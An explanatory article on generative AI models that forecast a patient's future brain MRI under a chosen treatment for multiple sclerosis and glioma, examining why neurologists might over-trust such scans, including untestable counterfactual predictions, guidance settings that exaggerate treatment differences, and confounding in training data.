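# Risks of clinicians over-trusting generated treatment trajectories in neurology

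## What a generated treatment trajectory is and where a neurologist would meet one

A generated treatment trajectory is a picture, or a short series of pictures, of how a patient's brain may look months or years from now under a stated treatment. The pictures come from a generative model, a type of artificial intelligence (AI) that learns to produce new images from many existing ones. The model uses the patient's present scan and a description of the treatment. Some models produce a complete magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, while others produce only a map of predicted new damage. Both outputs are generated scans, meaning that no scanner acquired them from the patient. Developers use the term conditioning for giving the model the information that steers its output, such as the present scan, the drug or the radiation dose. If a user changes only the drug or the dose, the model can produce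 a different trajectory for the same brain.

Developers want doctors to use that comparison when choosing a treatment, but doctors may trust it more than the evidence justifies. Researchers have built such models for multiple sclerosis and for glioma, a family of brain tumours, and an imagined patient with each disease illustrates the risk.

### A choice of drug and a course of radiotherapy

In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. In the relapsing form, symptoms such as blurred vision or weak legs flare up and then fade, at least partly. A 34-year-old woman with this form might have to choose between two drugs. Interferon beta-1a, which patients inject, has been used for decades and has a modest effect. Ocrelizumab, an antibody given by infusion, removes B cells, a type of immune cell. It suppresses the disease much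 more strongly but makes patients more vulnerable to infection.

Her scans show more of the disease than her symptoms do, because many of the damaged patches, called lesions, cause no symptoms she would notice. Lesions appear as white spots on T2-weighted images, which show watery tissue as bright. Radiologists compare each follow-up scan with an earlier one and look for new or enlarging T2 lesions, the usual sign that the disease is active. If such lesions appear while she takes interferon, her neurologist will consider a stronger drug even if she feels well. A scan without them is a reason to continue interferon.

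The average effect of the choice is well known. *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks* (Favero, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a lesion-forecasting model trained on data from randomised trials in which patients had scans before treatment and again after one and two years. In the training data, 33.7 percent of the patients on subcutaneous interferon beta-1a had at least one new or enlarging T2 lesion during the second year, against 1.5 percent of those on ocrelizumab. About two thirds of the interferon patients therefore had none that year. The woman would like to know whether she would be one of them, because then the gentler drug might be enough. A generated treatment trajectory appears to answer that question, which trial averages cannot do.

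Suppose a 58-year-old man has glioblastoma, the most aggressive primary brain cancer in adults. *Brain-WM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) puts median survival at 11 to 15 months. Surgeons have removed as much of his tumour as they safely could, and he is about to start the standard treatment. He will receive 60 gray of radiation (the gray is the unit of absorbed dose) in many small doses, along with the chemotherapy drug temozolomide, and then six more cycles of temozolomide alone. The radiation also injures healthy brain. *3D-GlioPREDICT* (Belkacemi, Huisman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 to 90 percent of patients suffer progressive and irreversible cognitive decline, and that doctors have no tool to predict how an individual brain will respond to the plan.

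His follow-up relies on several kinds of MRI. T1-weighted images show anatomy. If they are taken after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent, they also show bright areas where the barrier between blood and brain has broken down, as it often does in active tumour. T2-FLAIR images show swelling and other abnormal tissue around the tumour. Doctors compare scans using the RANO criteria, a set of rules for deciding whether a tumour is shrinking, stable or growing, and may continue, adapt or stop treatment based on the result. This is sometimes hard to decide because radiotherapy can cause pseudoprogression, a temporary change that looks like tumour growth but is not.

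For patients like him, Huisman, Belkacemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified flow-based prediction of post-treatment brain MRI from pre-radiotherapy priors*, built a model that needs only information available before radiotherapy starts: the baseline scan, a map of the planned radiation dose, the chemotherapy and the number of days ahead to predict. It produces a slice of the future scan in 0.3 seconds, fast enough for use during an appointment. The team hopes that doctors could use the predictions to adjust the dose, sparing healthy tissue while still treating the tumour, and that seeing a predicted scan would help patients share in the decision. They also suggest that doctors could leave a longer interval between follow-up scans when the model predicts a low risk of early recurrence. If that prediction were wrong, the longer interval would also delay the scan that could reveal the error.

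### Predictions that a real scan can check, and those that none can

Huisman and colleagues demonstrated what such a tool would show a doctor. For one patient, they generated nine versions of the same brain slice at day 224, one for each combination of three radiation doses (the prescribed dose, 20 percent less and 20 percent more) and three options for further treatment (none, temozolomide, or a second round of radiotherapy with temozolomide). The model predicted less loss of brain tissue with less radiation, and swelling on the right side of the brain without chemotherapy.

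The patient received the prescribed dose and temozolomide. The scan generated for that combination is a factual prediction, which the team could compare with the real follow-up scan. The other eight scans are counterfactual predictions, for treatments the patient did not receive. They have no real scans to be compared with, since there can be no scan of this patient's brain on day 224 after 20 percent less radiation, for example. A treatment contrast, the difference between scans generated for one patient under two treatments, cannot be checked directly either, because at least one of the two has no matching real scan.

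When the woman with multiple sclerosis meets her neurologist, neither of her two generated scans has a real counterpart yet. Once she chooses a drug, the scan generated for it can be checked a year or two later, but the other never can. Switching drugs afterwards does not solve this. If she takes interferon for a year and then moves to ocrelizumab, her next scan will show the effect of ocrelizumab on a brain that is a year older, has already been treated with interferon and may have new lesions, not what would have happened if she had started with ocrelizumab. Randomised trials can test whether a model correctly predicts the average difference between two drugs, but not the difference for her.

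The published evidence is divided in the same way. Favero and colleagues tested their factual predictions by checking whether the model could identify patients who would have at least one new or enlarging lesion in the second year. For interferon beta-1a, the area under the curve was 0.705. This means that, given one patient with such a lesion and one without, the model ranked them correctly about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure for ocrelizumab was higher, at 0.868, but it is weak evidence because, at an activity rate of 1.5 percent, a test group of fifty-odd patients would include only one or two with such a lesion.

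Those scores also come from a version of the model that received a scan from one year into treatment as well as the pre-treatment scan. A patient choosing her first drug doesn't have the one-year scan. For counterfactual predictions, the team retrained the model on pre-treatment scans alone and showed a few examples, in which the model predicted fewer lesions with stronger drugs. They left the quantitative analysis of treatment effects to future work, so the predictions that would matter most to her are the least tested.

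### Other software that resembles it

A risk score condenses a scan into a number or a category. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears AI-powered, MRI-derived Prognostic Tool for Assessing Breast Cancer Recurrence* (2026) describes a tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recently cleared for assessing the risk that breast cancer will return. In neurology, Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) mentions brain MRI software that may help predict whether mild cognitive impairment will progress to Alzheimer's disease. A stated risk of 20 percent makes the uncertainty explicit, and researchers can test it by counting how many of a hundred such patients have the bad outcome. A generated scan shows one outcome in detail, with lesions of a certain size in certain places, but the image alone doesn't show how likely that outcome was.

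AI also improves or converts images of the patient's current condition. *Subtle Medical Gets FDA Clearance for CT Image Enhancement Software* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes software that reduces noise in computed tomography (CT) scans. *MRI2CT Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Imaging Platform* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes NextMR, which produces three-dimensional views of the bones of the lower spine from an ordinary MRI. Such software can make mistakes too, but a doctor who doubts the result can order a CT scan the same day, while no scan done today can confirm a prediction of how the brain will look next year.

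The method most similar to a generated trajectory is mechanistic simulation, which forecasts a tumour's growth from equations about how cells multiply and spread. Wang and colleagues say this approach is easy to interpret but struggles with the variety among patients and needs a lot of manual tuning. A specialist can look at the growth rate in such a simulation and object that it is too low. A generative model has no equivalent setting to inspect, because it learned its patterns from past scans. Some errors are therefore easier to find in a simulation, though its equations may still be wrong.

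### Trusting too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. It stems from automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring output that is right.

Suppose the model wrongly shows the woman's brain free of new lesions after two years on interferon. If her neurologist prescribes interferon because of that prediction, that is over-reliance, and she may suffer damage that ocrelizumab would have prevented. Under-reliance can cause the same harm if the model correctly shows many new lesions on interferon, but the neurologist dismisses the prediction and prescribes interferon anyway. A safety measure that only teaches doctors to be suspicious of the model would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

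In both stories, her real follow-up scan eventually shows whether the interferon prediction was right. Over-reliance can also go undetected. If the model wrongly shows many lesions on interferon and she takes ocrelizumab as a result, her next scan will very probably be clean. Everyone involved may conclude that the model helped her, although she might have done equally well on interferon without the added risk of infection. This experience would strengthen a neurologist's trust in the tool, even though the prediction behind the decision was never tested.

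General warnings of this kind are already common. The review article *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Neurology* lists automation bias among the pitfalls of AI in brain imaging, along with deskilling, in which trainees lose the chance to develop their own diagnostic skills. Most of the tools it discusses measure or flag something in a scan, such as a blocked artery in a stroke patient or a lesion in multiple sclerosis. The neurologist can look at that scan too, but has no original to look at when the scan is generated.

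### How far the technology has got

Generated treatment trajectories are still at the research stage. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider field of models that represent a patient's changing condition and predict how it will evolve, in some cases under a chosen treatment. They screened 1,455 records from searches in July 2026 and found 14 studies that met their strict definition. That number overstates the evidence on treatment choice, because the definition also admits models with no treatment input, and the field includes tasks such as guiding an ultrasound probe. Most of the work they describe is retrospective (using records of patients whose treatment is already over), limited to a single task, or preclinical. More than half of the 14 studies were available as preprints.

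*Brain-WM* is among the more ambitious systems in the review. Its developers tested it on patients from outside institutions and present it as a sandbox where clinicians can explore counterfactual scenarios. It also recommends the next treatment, so a neurologist using it would receive the advice and the picture supporting it from the same model. Fan and colleagues note that the evaluation did not explicitly compare alternative treatments.

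No treatment-conditioned generator of brain scans appears in the available accounts of regulatory clearances or clinical trials. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list and reported that, as of September 2026, none of them used generative AI. That finding depends on how generative AI is defined, since a product like NextMR already produces views that no scanner acquired, though they depict the present, not a predicted future. Mesko covers only the United States, and Fan and colleagues searched for papers, not trial registrations, so they could have missed a European clearance or a registered trial with no publications yet.

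The rules are unsettled. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked manufacturers, clinicians and the public how it should assess generative AI devices before and after they reach the market, with comments due by 19 October. The ASCO Post, a cancer-medicine newspaper, notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

A neurologist could come across a generated trajectory well before any product reaches the clinic, because the code for *Brain-WM* and *3D-GlioPREDICT* is online and a hospital research group can run it on its own patients' scans. Huisman and colleagues call their technology "not yet mature" and want proof, before broad clinical use, that physicians would make the same decisions from predicted images as from real ones.

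## How the models generate a future scan for a chosen treatment

The model starts with random noise and turns it into a brain scan over a series of steps, each guided by the patient's baseline scan and the chosen treatment. The result is a new image rather than an edited copy of the baseline scan, and it resembles the patient's brain because the baseline scan is among the inputs. Since the starting noise is random, two runs for the same patient and treatment produce slightly different scans.

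### From noise to an image

The usual method is diffusion, in which a neural network learns from images that researchers have deliberately spoiled with noise. Liu, Fuster-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment-aware Diffusion Probabilistic Model for Longitudinal MRI Generation*, use it in a model for glioma called TaDiff. They take a real follow-up scan, mix it with noise and train the network to estimate the noise they added. The mixture is

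$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the real follow-up scan, $\epsilon$ is pure noise and $t$ is the step number, up to 600. The value of $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so the scan fades while the noise takes over. With the noise schedule in the paper, the scan has a weight of about 0.47 at step 300 and the noise a weight of about 0.88. By step 600 the scan has all but vanished.

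The network also receives the patient's earlier scans and the treatment. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its estimate of the noise and the noise the team added. When noise hides most of the follow-up scan, the earlier scans and the treatment are the best clues to what the scan shows. For instance, if scans from the weeks of chemoradiotherapy tend to show more swelling, the network reduces its error by linking that treatment with swelling, whether or not the treatment causes it.

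To generate a scan, TaDiff starts from pure noise at step 600. It estimates the noise, removes a fraction of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and repeats this until step 0. Because no real follow-up scan exists yet, the image's content has to come from the patient's earlier scans, the treatment input, the random noise and whatever the network learned from other patients.

Rectified flow needs fewer steps because it mixes the scan and the noise along a straight line. Belkacemi and colleagues use the formula

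$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

with $t$ running from 0 (the scan) to 1 (the noise). Halfway along, each has a weight of one half. The network learns the velocity, $x_0 - \epsilon$, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the scan. If it could predict this perfectly, one step would be enough. But many different scans could lie at the end of the line, and from pure noise the network can only aim at something like their average. It therefore takes a few steps and corrects its direction each time.

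Huisman and colleagues report that older diffusion models needed 1,000 to 4,000 steps, while rectified flow needs 1 to 30. Their model uses four steps, which lets it produce a slice in 0.3 seconds. Brain-WM uses the same straight-line formula with 50 steps. Fast generation lets a doctor try dozens of treatments in one appointment and choose the one with the best-looking scan.

During training, the treatment input was always the treatment the patient received. If a doctor enters a different one, the model runs the same steps and can produce an equally sharp scan. None of the published sampling procedures checks whether similar patients in the training data received that treatment.

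### A label, a dose map or a sentence

The simplest way to enter a treatment is as a category label. The multiple sclerosis model that Favero and colleagues built at McGill University has six labels, one for each trial arm. It converts each label into an embedding, a list of numbers learned during training, and feeds this into the network along with the step number. TaDiff has only two labels, chemoradiotherapy and temozolomide, each paired with a day.

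A treatment label doesn't record differences between patients who share it, such as whether a patient on interferon injects every dose or skips half of them. One patient in Liu and colleagues' test of TaDiff had a second operation between days 267 and 365, during the temozolomide phase. The model had no label for surgery and predicted a much larger tumour than the scan after the operation showed.

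Radiotherapy has to be described in more detail because the dose varies across the brain. Treatment planning already produces a dose map, a three-dimensional image in which each voxel (a 3D pixel) holds the planned dose at that point. Huisman and colleagues stack a slice of this map onto the matching slice of the baseline scan, like an extra colour channel, so the network receives the dose and anatomy for each spot together. The type of chemotherapy and the number of days enter separately through cross-attention, which lets the network use them while it processes the image.

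To simulate 20 percent more radiation, the team multiplied every voxel of the dose map by 1.2. They had scaled the doses so that 1 was the highest in their group of patients, so the multiplied values can be higher than any in the training data, and the model still generates an image from them.

Belkacemi and colleagues feed in the dose map through a ControlNet, an add-on that steers an existing image generator. They first trained a network to produce realistic brain scans without any information about a patient or a treatment. They then froze it, copied part of it and trained the copy to use the baseline scan, the dose map and the number of days. The copy's signals enter the frozen network through connections that start at zero, so the copy has no influence until training adjusts those connections to reduce the error.

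This design keeps the frozen network's ability to generate realistic brain scans. But that network was trained without any treatment information, and much of a generated scan's realism comes from it, so a realistic scan is poor evidence that the model has predicted the treatment's effect correctly.

The McGill model also uses a ControlNet, but its underlying network receives the treatment label. That network first learns what new lesions look like in each trial arm, and therefore how the arms differ as groups. The model then learns, through the ControlNet, to use a patient's scan to predict that patient's lesions.

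Text is the most flexible input. Wang and colleagues give Brain-WM a short description of the patient's age, sex, diagnosis and previous treatment, followed by the proposed treatment and the interval, such as surgery and chemoradiotherapy over 92 days. However, the treatment part has only five categories: surgery, chemoradiotherapy, radiotherapy alone, temozolomide, and one category covering both active monitoring and participation in a clinical trial. A patient who is only being monitored can therefore have the same treatment input as one taking an experimental drug.

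### How a software setting can widen the gap between treatments

Changing the treatment input may barely change the picture. Developers often strengthen the effect of an input with classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced for image generators in general. They train one network to work both with and without the conditioning information. In most training examples the network receives that information, and in a random share of them a blank replaces it. The McGill team blanked out the treatment 10 percent of the time. To generate an image, the software combines the two noise estimates:

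$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t, c) = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - w\,\epsilon(x_t)$$

Here $c$ is the condition, such as the drug, and $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the estimate with the condition left blank. The developer chooses the guidance strength $w$. When $w$ is zero, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. Higher values push the image away from what the model would draw without the condition and towards the features that distinguish that condition.

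The effect on a comparison of two treatments follows from subtraction. Take treatments A and B for the same patient, at the same step and with the same noisy image, and blank out only the treatment. The blank estimate is identical for both, so it cancels:

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t, A) - \tilde\epsilon(x_t, B) = (1+w)\,\bigl[\epsilon(x_t, A) - \epsilon(x_t, B)\bigr]$$

Changing the software setting $w$ to 2 makes the difference at that step three times the one the model learned, even though the patient, the training data and the network stay the same.

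The gap between the finished scans will not be exactly three times as large, because the two images diverge over the later steps and the network responds to each differently. A simple case still gives an idea of its size. Suppose tumour volumes follow a bell curve with the same wide spread on two drugs, but average 1 millilitre lower on one of them. At $w = 2$, the generated tumours would differ by about 3 millilitres on average. The slight advantage in the data would look like a clear one to a doctor comparing the two scans.

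Guidance also makes repeated runs look more alike. When Ho and Salimans increase its strength on three overlapping groups of points, each group moves away from the others and crowds into a smaller area. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) shows the same loss of variety with a different set of points. For the woman choosing between interferon and ocrelizumab, strong guidance could make the drugs' predicted effects look more different and each prediction look more certain.

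Guidance can even alter features unrelated to the requested change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested guidance on mammograms and chest X-rays. In one example, changing the breast density in a mammogram also added extra circular skin markers. Changing the patient's sex in chest X-rays with ordinary guidance shifted the paper's measure of unrelated attributes by 10.7 points. Using separate guidance strengths for the attributes that should change and those that should not cut this shift to 0.6 points.

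That remedy works only if the developer can specify beforehand which features the change should affect. For a brain after radiotherapy, those features are much of what doctors hope to learn from the model. Xia and colleagues also note that their "effectiveness" measure is of how strongly an image shows the requested change, "rather than a causal treatment effect".

How much of this applies depends on the system. The published sampling procedures for TaDiff and 3D-GlioPREDICT have no guidance step. Favero and colleagues use guided sampling but give no value for $w$, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between drugs in their example images comes from guidance. The same comparison at $w = 0$ would show this.

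*Pre to Post-Treatment Glioblastoma MRI Prediction using a Latent Diffusion Model* (Leclercq and Bougleux, 2025) describes a different use of the technique, in a model trained and tested on data from 140 patients. The model guides the image with survival information, including how the tumour developed after treatment. A doctor who is still choosing a treatment doesn't have that information and could only enter an assumed outcome, which guidance would then make more visible in the scan.

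### The systems and their data

The main systems differ in what they need to know about the patient and in what they give back.

| System | Patient information | Treatment input | Data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaDiff | Three earlier scans | Label and day | 23 patients, 225 scans | MRI slices, tumour outline, uncertainty map |
| McGill model | Pre-treatment scan, with or without a one-year scan | Label for one of six trial arms | 2,131 samples | Map of new or enlarging lesions |
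| Amsterdam 2D model | One scan before radiotherapy | Dose map and type of chemotherapy | 25 patients, 257 scans | MRI slices |
| 3D-GlioPREDICT | One scan before radiotherapy | Dose map | The same 25 patients | Whole-brain MRI |
| Brain-WM | Current scan, age, sex, treatment history | Text with five treatment categories | 527 patients, 1,659 timepoints | Whole-brain MRI, recommended next treatment |
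| CLARITY | Current scan, genetic markers, treatment history | Text | 203 patients, 654 follow-up scans | Survival estimate, no scan |

The glioma systems are less independent than they appear in the table. TaDiff and both Amsterdam models learned from the same public collection of patients at Oslo University Hospital, who all had surgery followed by the standard radiotherapy and temozolomide. Brain-WM's data come from three other public collections. CLARITY's glioma model learned from one of these three and was tested on another. When two models that share training data agree about a patient, the shared data may be part of the reason.

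Liu and colleagues had few patients to train TaDiff on, so they varied which scan in each series it had to predict. Half of the time it predicted a later scan from earlier ones, and otherwise it filled in a scan from the middle or the start of the series. Huisman and colleagues object that TaDiff needs several scans over time, which a patient does not have before radiotherapy. TaDiff can repeat the latest scan when there are fewer than three, but its developers describe using it during follow-up. They suggest that a forecast of rapid growth might prompt a clinician to re-evaluate the treatment plan and order the next MRI sooner. If the clinician only orders the MRI sooner, a wrong forecast leads to one extra scan, which then reveals the error.

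The McGill samples come from trials of placebo, laquinimod (which has no proven benefit), two forms of interferon beta-1a, dimethyl fumarate and ocrelizumab. Group sizes range from 193 samples for dimethyl fumarate to 574 for ocrelizumab. The model covers only the 15 central slices, where most patients' new lesions appear.

Because new lesions are small and many patients have none, the team gave lesion areas ten times the normal weight in training. They also trained the ControlNet on a balanced mix of patients with and without new lesions. Both choices help the model find lesions, but the rate of new lesions in its generated scans may not match the real rate.

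Favero and colleagues want to give clinicians "a range of plausible future images" under different treatments. They also expect these images to "increase the trustworthiness of predictions through enhanced explainability". The argument about trustworthiness is weak because a lesion map shows in detail what the model predicts, but not why. A doctor who trusts the prediction more after seeing the map has no new evidence that it is right. Some of the paper's figures lay the generated lesions over the patient's real baseline scan, which helps the viewer locate them but also places predicted damage in an otherwise real image.

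The Amsterdam 2D model generates three kinds of MRI (T1-weighted images with and without contrast, and T2-FLAIR) but handles each slice separately, so it can't account for a tumour or a high dose outside the slice. To compare treatments, Huisman and colleagues subtract one generated scan from another and colour the differences red or blue, leaving out the smallest ones. This makes a treatment contrast easy to see, but the colours show only how far two predictions differ. The version of the model without treatment inputs matched real follow-up scans about as closely as the version with them.

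3D-GlioPREDICT works on the whole brain, which requires far more memory. Belkacemi and colleagues therefore compress each scan to a quarter of its size in each dimension, run rectified flow on the compressed version and expand the result. The process takes ten steps and about five seconds. Compression can blur fine detail, particularly around the cavity left by surgery, where doctors look for signs that the tumour has returned.

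The team also left chemotherapy out of the model's inputs and limited its output to T1-weighted images without contrast, so it can't show the contrast enhancement that doctors use to judge whether a tumour is active. Its intended use is narrow. Planners would vary the dose map for one patient and compare what each acceptable plan might do to the brain.

Brain-WM produces three kinds of whole-brain MRI alongside its treatment recommendation. The model was trained to reproduce the treatment that came next in each patient's record, so its recommendation predicts what doctors would do rather than which treatment would work best. It bases the recommendation on the current scan and the patient's history. It does not generate a scan for each option and choose the most favourable, although Wang and colleagues say that predicted tumour trajectories inform the planning, and scan generation and treatment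 planning share half of the network's layers. A neurologist who saw the recommendation next to a reassuring generated scan could easily mistake the scan for the reason behind the recommendation.

Wang and colleagues call the system a "risk-free sandbox" in which clinicians could also "optimize patient healthcare". Exploring scenarios carries no direct risk to a patient, but optimising care means acting on the results, and a wrong scan can then do harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system simplifies treatment and lacks radiation dose maps and molecular markers. They plan to test it prospectively as a decision-support tool with a human in the loop.

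### A simulator that draws no scan

A system can simulate treatments without producing an image. *CLARITY* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2025) converts the patient's MRI into a list of numbers that represents the state of the disease. It combines these with genetic markers, the treatment history, a written description of a proposed therapy and the time until the next assessment. It then predicts the numbers that a future scan would yield and uses them to estimate a risk score and the patient's chance of surviving one year.

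A general-purpose language model, such as GPT-5, proposes the therapies. CLARITY scores each one and returns the scores to the language model, which suggests new combinations. After three rounds, the system selects the therapy with the lowest predicted risk. That therapy is more likely than the others to be one whose risk CLARITY has underestimated, and this effect grows as the system tries more therapies.

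Ding and colleagues argue that treatment decisions depend less on how a future scan looks than on the features that track the disease. They tested this by comparing CLARITY's predictions with those of a diffusion model that drew a scan and then converted it into numbers. CLARITY's numbers were about twice as close to those from the real follow-up scan. CLARITY took 0.34 seconds, compared with 38.6 seconds for a diffusion model with 1,000 steps. The speed advantage would be smaller against rectified flow, since 3D-GlioPREDICT needs only about five seconds for a whole brain.

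CLARITY does not generate an image, which gives it the advantages of a risk score but removes a safeguard. A radiologist might notice that a generated scan shows tumour in an impossible place or a ventricle that has shrunk for no reason, but could not spot such errors in CLARITY's internal numbers.

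## Whether the difference between two generated scans is an effect of treatment

Suppose a model generates two future scans for the man with glioblastoma, one with temozolomide and one without, and the tumour is smaller in the scan with the drug. Temozolomide may be the reason, but the same difference would appear if the patients who received it in the training data were healthier to begin with, and the scans would look just as convincing. To tell these explanations apart, a doctor has to know how the patients in the training data came to receive their treatments.

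### Two possible outcomes for one patient

Statisticians define a treatment effect by comparing potential outcomes, the outcomes that one patient would have under each treatment. If the woman with multiple sclerosis would develop three new lesions on interferon and none on ocrelizumab, the effect of choosing ocrelizumab is three fewer lesions. The effect is written $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$, where $Y_i(1)$ is her lesion count on ocrelizumab and $Y_i(0)$ is her count on interferon. She can start with only one of the drugs, so nobody can measure both counts.

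Durso-Finley, Falet and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Future Lesion Activity and Treatment Effect in Multiple Sclerosis*, call this individual effect "fundamentally unobservable" and estimate an average instead:

$$\tau(x) = E[Y(1)\mid X=x] - E[Y(0)\mid X=x]$$

Here $x$ stands for everything the model knows about a patient, such as the baseline scan, age and sex, and $E$ for the average over all patients who share $x$. The result is the conditional average treatment effect. Medical records can't supply it directly, because they show the outcome on ocrelizumab only for patients who took ocrelizumab. A generative model learns what happens on ocrelizumab from one group of patients and what happens on interferon from another. The difference between the groups equals the treatment effect only under exchangeability, positivity and consistency, the conditions Fan and colleagues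 list.

Exchangeability, or the absence of unmeasured confounding, requires that among patients who look the same to the model, those who received one treatment had the same prospects as those who received the other. Hospital records often violate this condition because doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are. The resulting false effect is called confounding by indication.

Positivity, or overlap, requires that similar patients in the training data received each of the treatments. If no frail patient in the data had intensive treatment, the model can only extrapolate its effect on frail patients from fit ones.

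Consistency requires treatments to be well defined, so that a label refers to the same treatment for every patient. Surgery is hard to define this way because surgeons remove different amounts of tissue. Wang and colleagues compared the volume of the region that Brain-WM marks as tumour while it generates a scan with the real tumour volume at follow-up. The correlation was 0.80 for patients under active monitoring and 0.77 for those on temozolomide, but 0.61 after surgery. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower correlation partly to differences between surgeons. A scan generated "with surgery" reflects some blend of past operations, and a doctor can't tell how closely that blend resembles the operation a particular surgeon is planning.

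### A benefit that does not exist

An invented example shows how large a false effect can be. Of 200 patients with glioma, 100 are fit and 100 are frail. The tumour progresses in 20 percent of the fit patients and 60 percent of the frail ones, whatever the treatment. Doctors give intensive treatment to 80 of the fit patients but only 20 of the frail ones, because they doubt that frail patients could tolerate it. The tumour therefore progresses in 28 percent of the patients treated intensively and 52 percent of the others, even though intensive treatment has no effect on progression.

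| Treatment | Fit patients who progress | Frail patients who progress | All patients who progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 28 of 100 |
| Standard | 4 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 52 of 100 |

A model that does not take frailty as an input can learn only the last column. It would predict progression in 28 percent of patients on intensive treatment and 52 percent on standard treatment, and its generated scans would tend to show larger tumours under standard treatment. A frail patient might then endure the side effects of intensive treatment without benefiting from it.

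If the records include frailty, the remedy is to average each treatment's results over the whole population, not just over the patients who happened to receive it:

$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_{l} E[Y\mid L=l, A=a]\,P(L=l)$$

Here $L$ is frailty and $A$ is the treatment. Half of the patients are fit, so each treatment gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 percent, and the false benefit disappears. Fan and colleagues present the general version, the g-formula, which covers a sequence of treatments with measurements in between. A model that generates one future state after another under a chosen plan in effect approximates this formula. Fan and colleagues point out that when the conditions fail, the same procedure reproduces how doctors selected patients in the past.

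More data from the same hospitals wouldn't correct the error, because the two figures would still be 28 and 52 percent with a million patients. Checking the model against real follow-up scans wouldn't reveal it either. Of the patients who received intensive treatment, 28 percent did progress, so the model's predictions for the treatment they received are right on average. If those same patients had received standard treatment, 28 percent would still have progressed, but the model predicts 52 percent.

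Fan and colleagues describe a real case of this error in a model of 147,173 patients in a health campaign that advertised directly to the public. When the developers simulated no further exposure to the campaign, the predicted rate of conversion, the response the campaign sought, rose from 0.31 to 0.89. Read as a causal effect, this would mean that the campaign suppressed the behaviour it promoted. The developers attributed the result to selection in who had seen the campaign. They could recognise the error because the result was absurd. A false benefit of chemotherapy would be harder to notice because it would look plausible.

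The records behind Brain-WM may have the same problem. Wang and colleagues write that doctors often have to depart from standard glioblastoma treatment because of advanced age, frailty or rapid progression. Brain-WM receives the patient's age and a scan, in which brain shrinkage may indicate some frailty, but it has no direct measure of how well the patient functions. Some confounding by indication therefore probably remains, and nobody has estimated how much.

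Wang and colleagues describe their design as "enforcing a causal dependency between treatment action and tumor evolution". That is true of the software, in which the treatment input helps determine the generated scan. But the frailty-blind model in the example has the same kind of dependency, and the treatment effect it predicts is false.

### Inputs that contain part of the answer

A treatment input can also contain information about what happened after the scan the model starts from. To get more training examples, Wang and colleagues paired every scan of a patient with every later one and described the treatment given in between. If a tumour grew back between the two scans and a surgeon then operated, the word "surgery" in the input also indicates that the tumour had returned. A doctor who enters "surgery" for a patient is asking about a planned operation, but the model learned partly from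 operations done because the disease had worsened after the earlier scan.

The survival-guided model by Leclercq and Bougleux uses future information more openly. It generates a scan for four months after the start of radiotherapy, and its survival input is whether the patient lived longer than the median. Because nobody knows this in advance, the researchers also built a realistic version, in which a separate classifier predicts it from the pre-treatment scan with a reported accuracy of 84 percent.

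Leclercq and Bougleux compared four versions. Around the tumour, similarity to the real follow-up scan, on a scale where 1 means identical, was 0.306 without survival information, 0.303 with the predicted survival class, 0.312 with the true class, and 0.313 with the true class in four finer categories. These differences are much smaller than the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.16, and Leclercq and Bougleux conclude that the guidance made no significant difference. This is unsurprising for the predicted class, since the classifier only uses information already in the scan. It is more surprising that the true class hardly helped either.

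This model has no treatment input, and its developers describe a single standard protocol as the usual first-line treatment. Switching the survival class from short to long would produce a scan typical of long-term survivors, but it wouldn't show the effect of any treatment, because survival is an outcome rather than a treatment.

### Doses that no patient received

The Amsterdam 2D model for glioma fails mainly on overlap, because its training data include no similar patients whose doctors planned the alternative treatments it simulates. Huisman and colleagues trained it on patients who all had the same standard protocol, but their grid of nine scans includes predictions for higher and lower doses, no chemotherapy and a second course of radiotherapy.

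The best argument for the model is that the dose varies within each brain, so it could learn what radiation does by comparing heavily irradiated tissue with tissue that received little. However, radiotherapists aim the highest dose at the tumour and its surroundings, where surgery, swelling and regrowth also change the tissue. Even within a single brain, the comparison is confounded by indication, because the tissue that received the most radiation was already the least healthy.

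The swelling that the model predicted at day 224 without chemotherapy could be a feature of late scans or of sicker patients that it has associated with the no-chemotherapy label. The standard protocol takes about eight months, so in patients who complete it, many of the scans without current chemotherapy were probably taken after that. When Huisman and colleagues changed only the number of days, the model began to predict swelling at around day 300. Other scans without current chemotherapy may come from patients who stopped early because of side effects or a growing tumour.

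Huisman and colleagues also trained versions of the model with and without the treatment inputs, but the test group contained only two patients and the differences were small, so they rightly draw no conclusion about whether those inputs work. The version with neither dose nor chemotherapy reached a structural similarity of 0.89 to the real follow-up scans, and the version with both reached 0.88. On two other measures of image error, the version with chemotherapy alone did best. The team chose the version with both inputs because only that version can simulate changes to both treatments.

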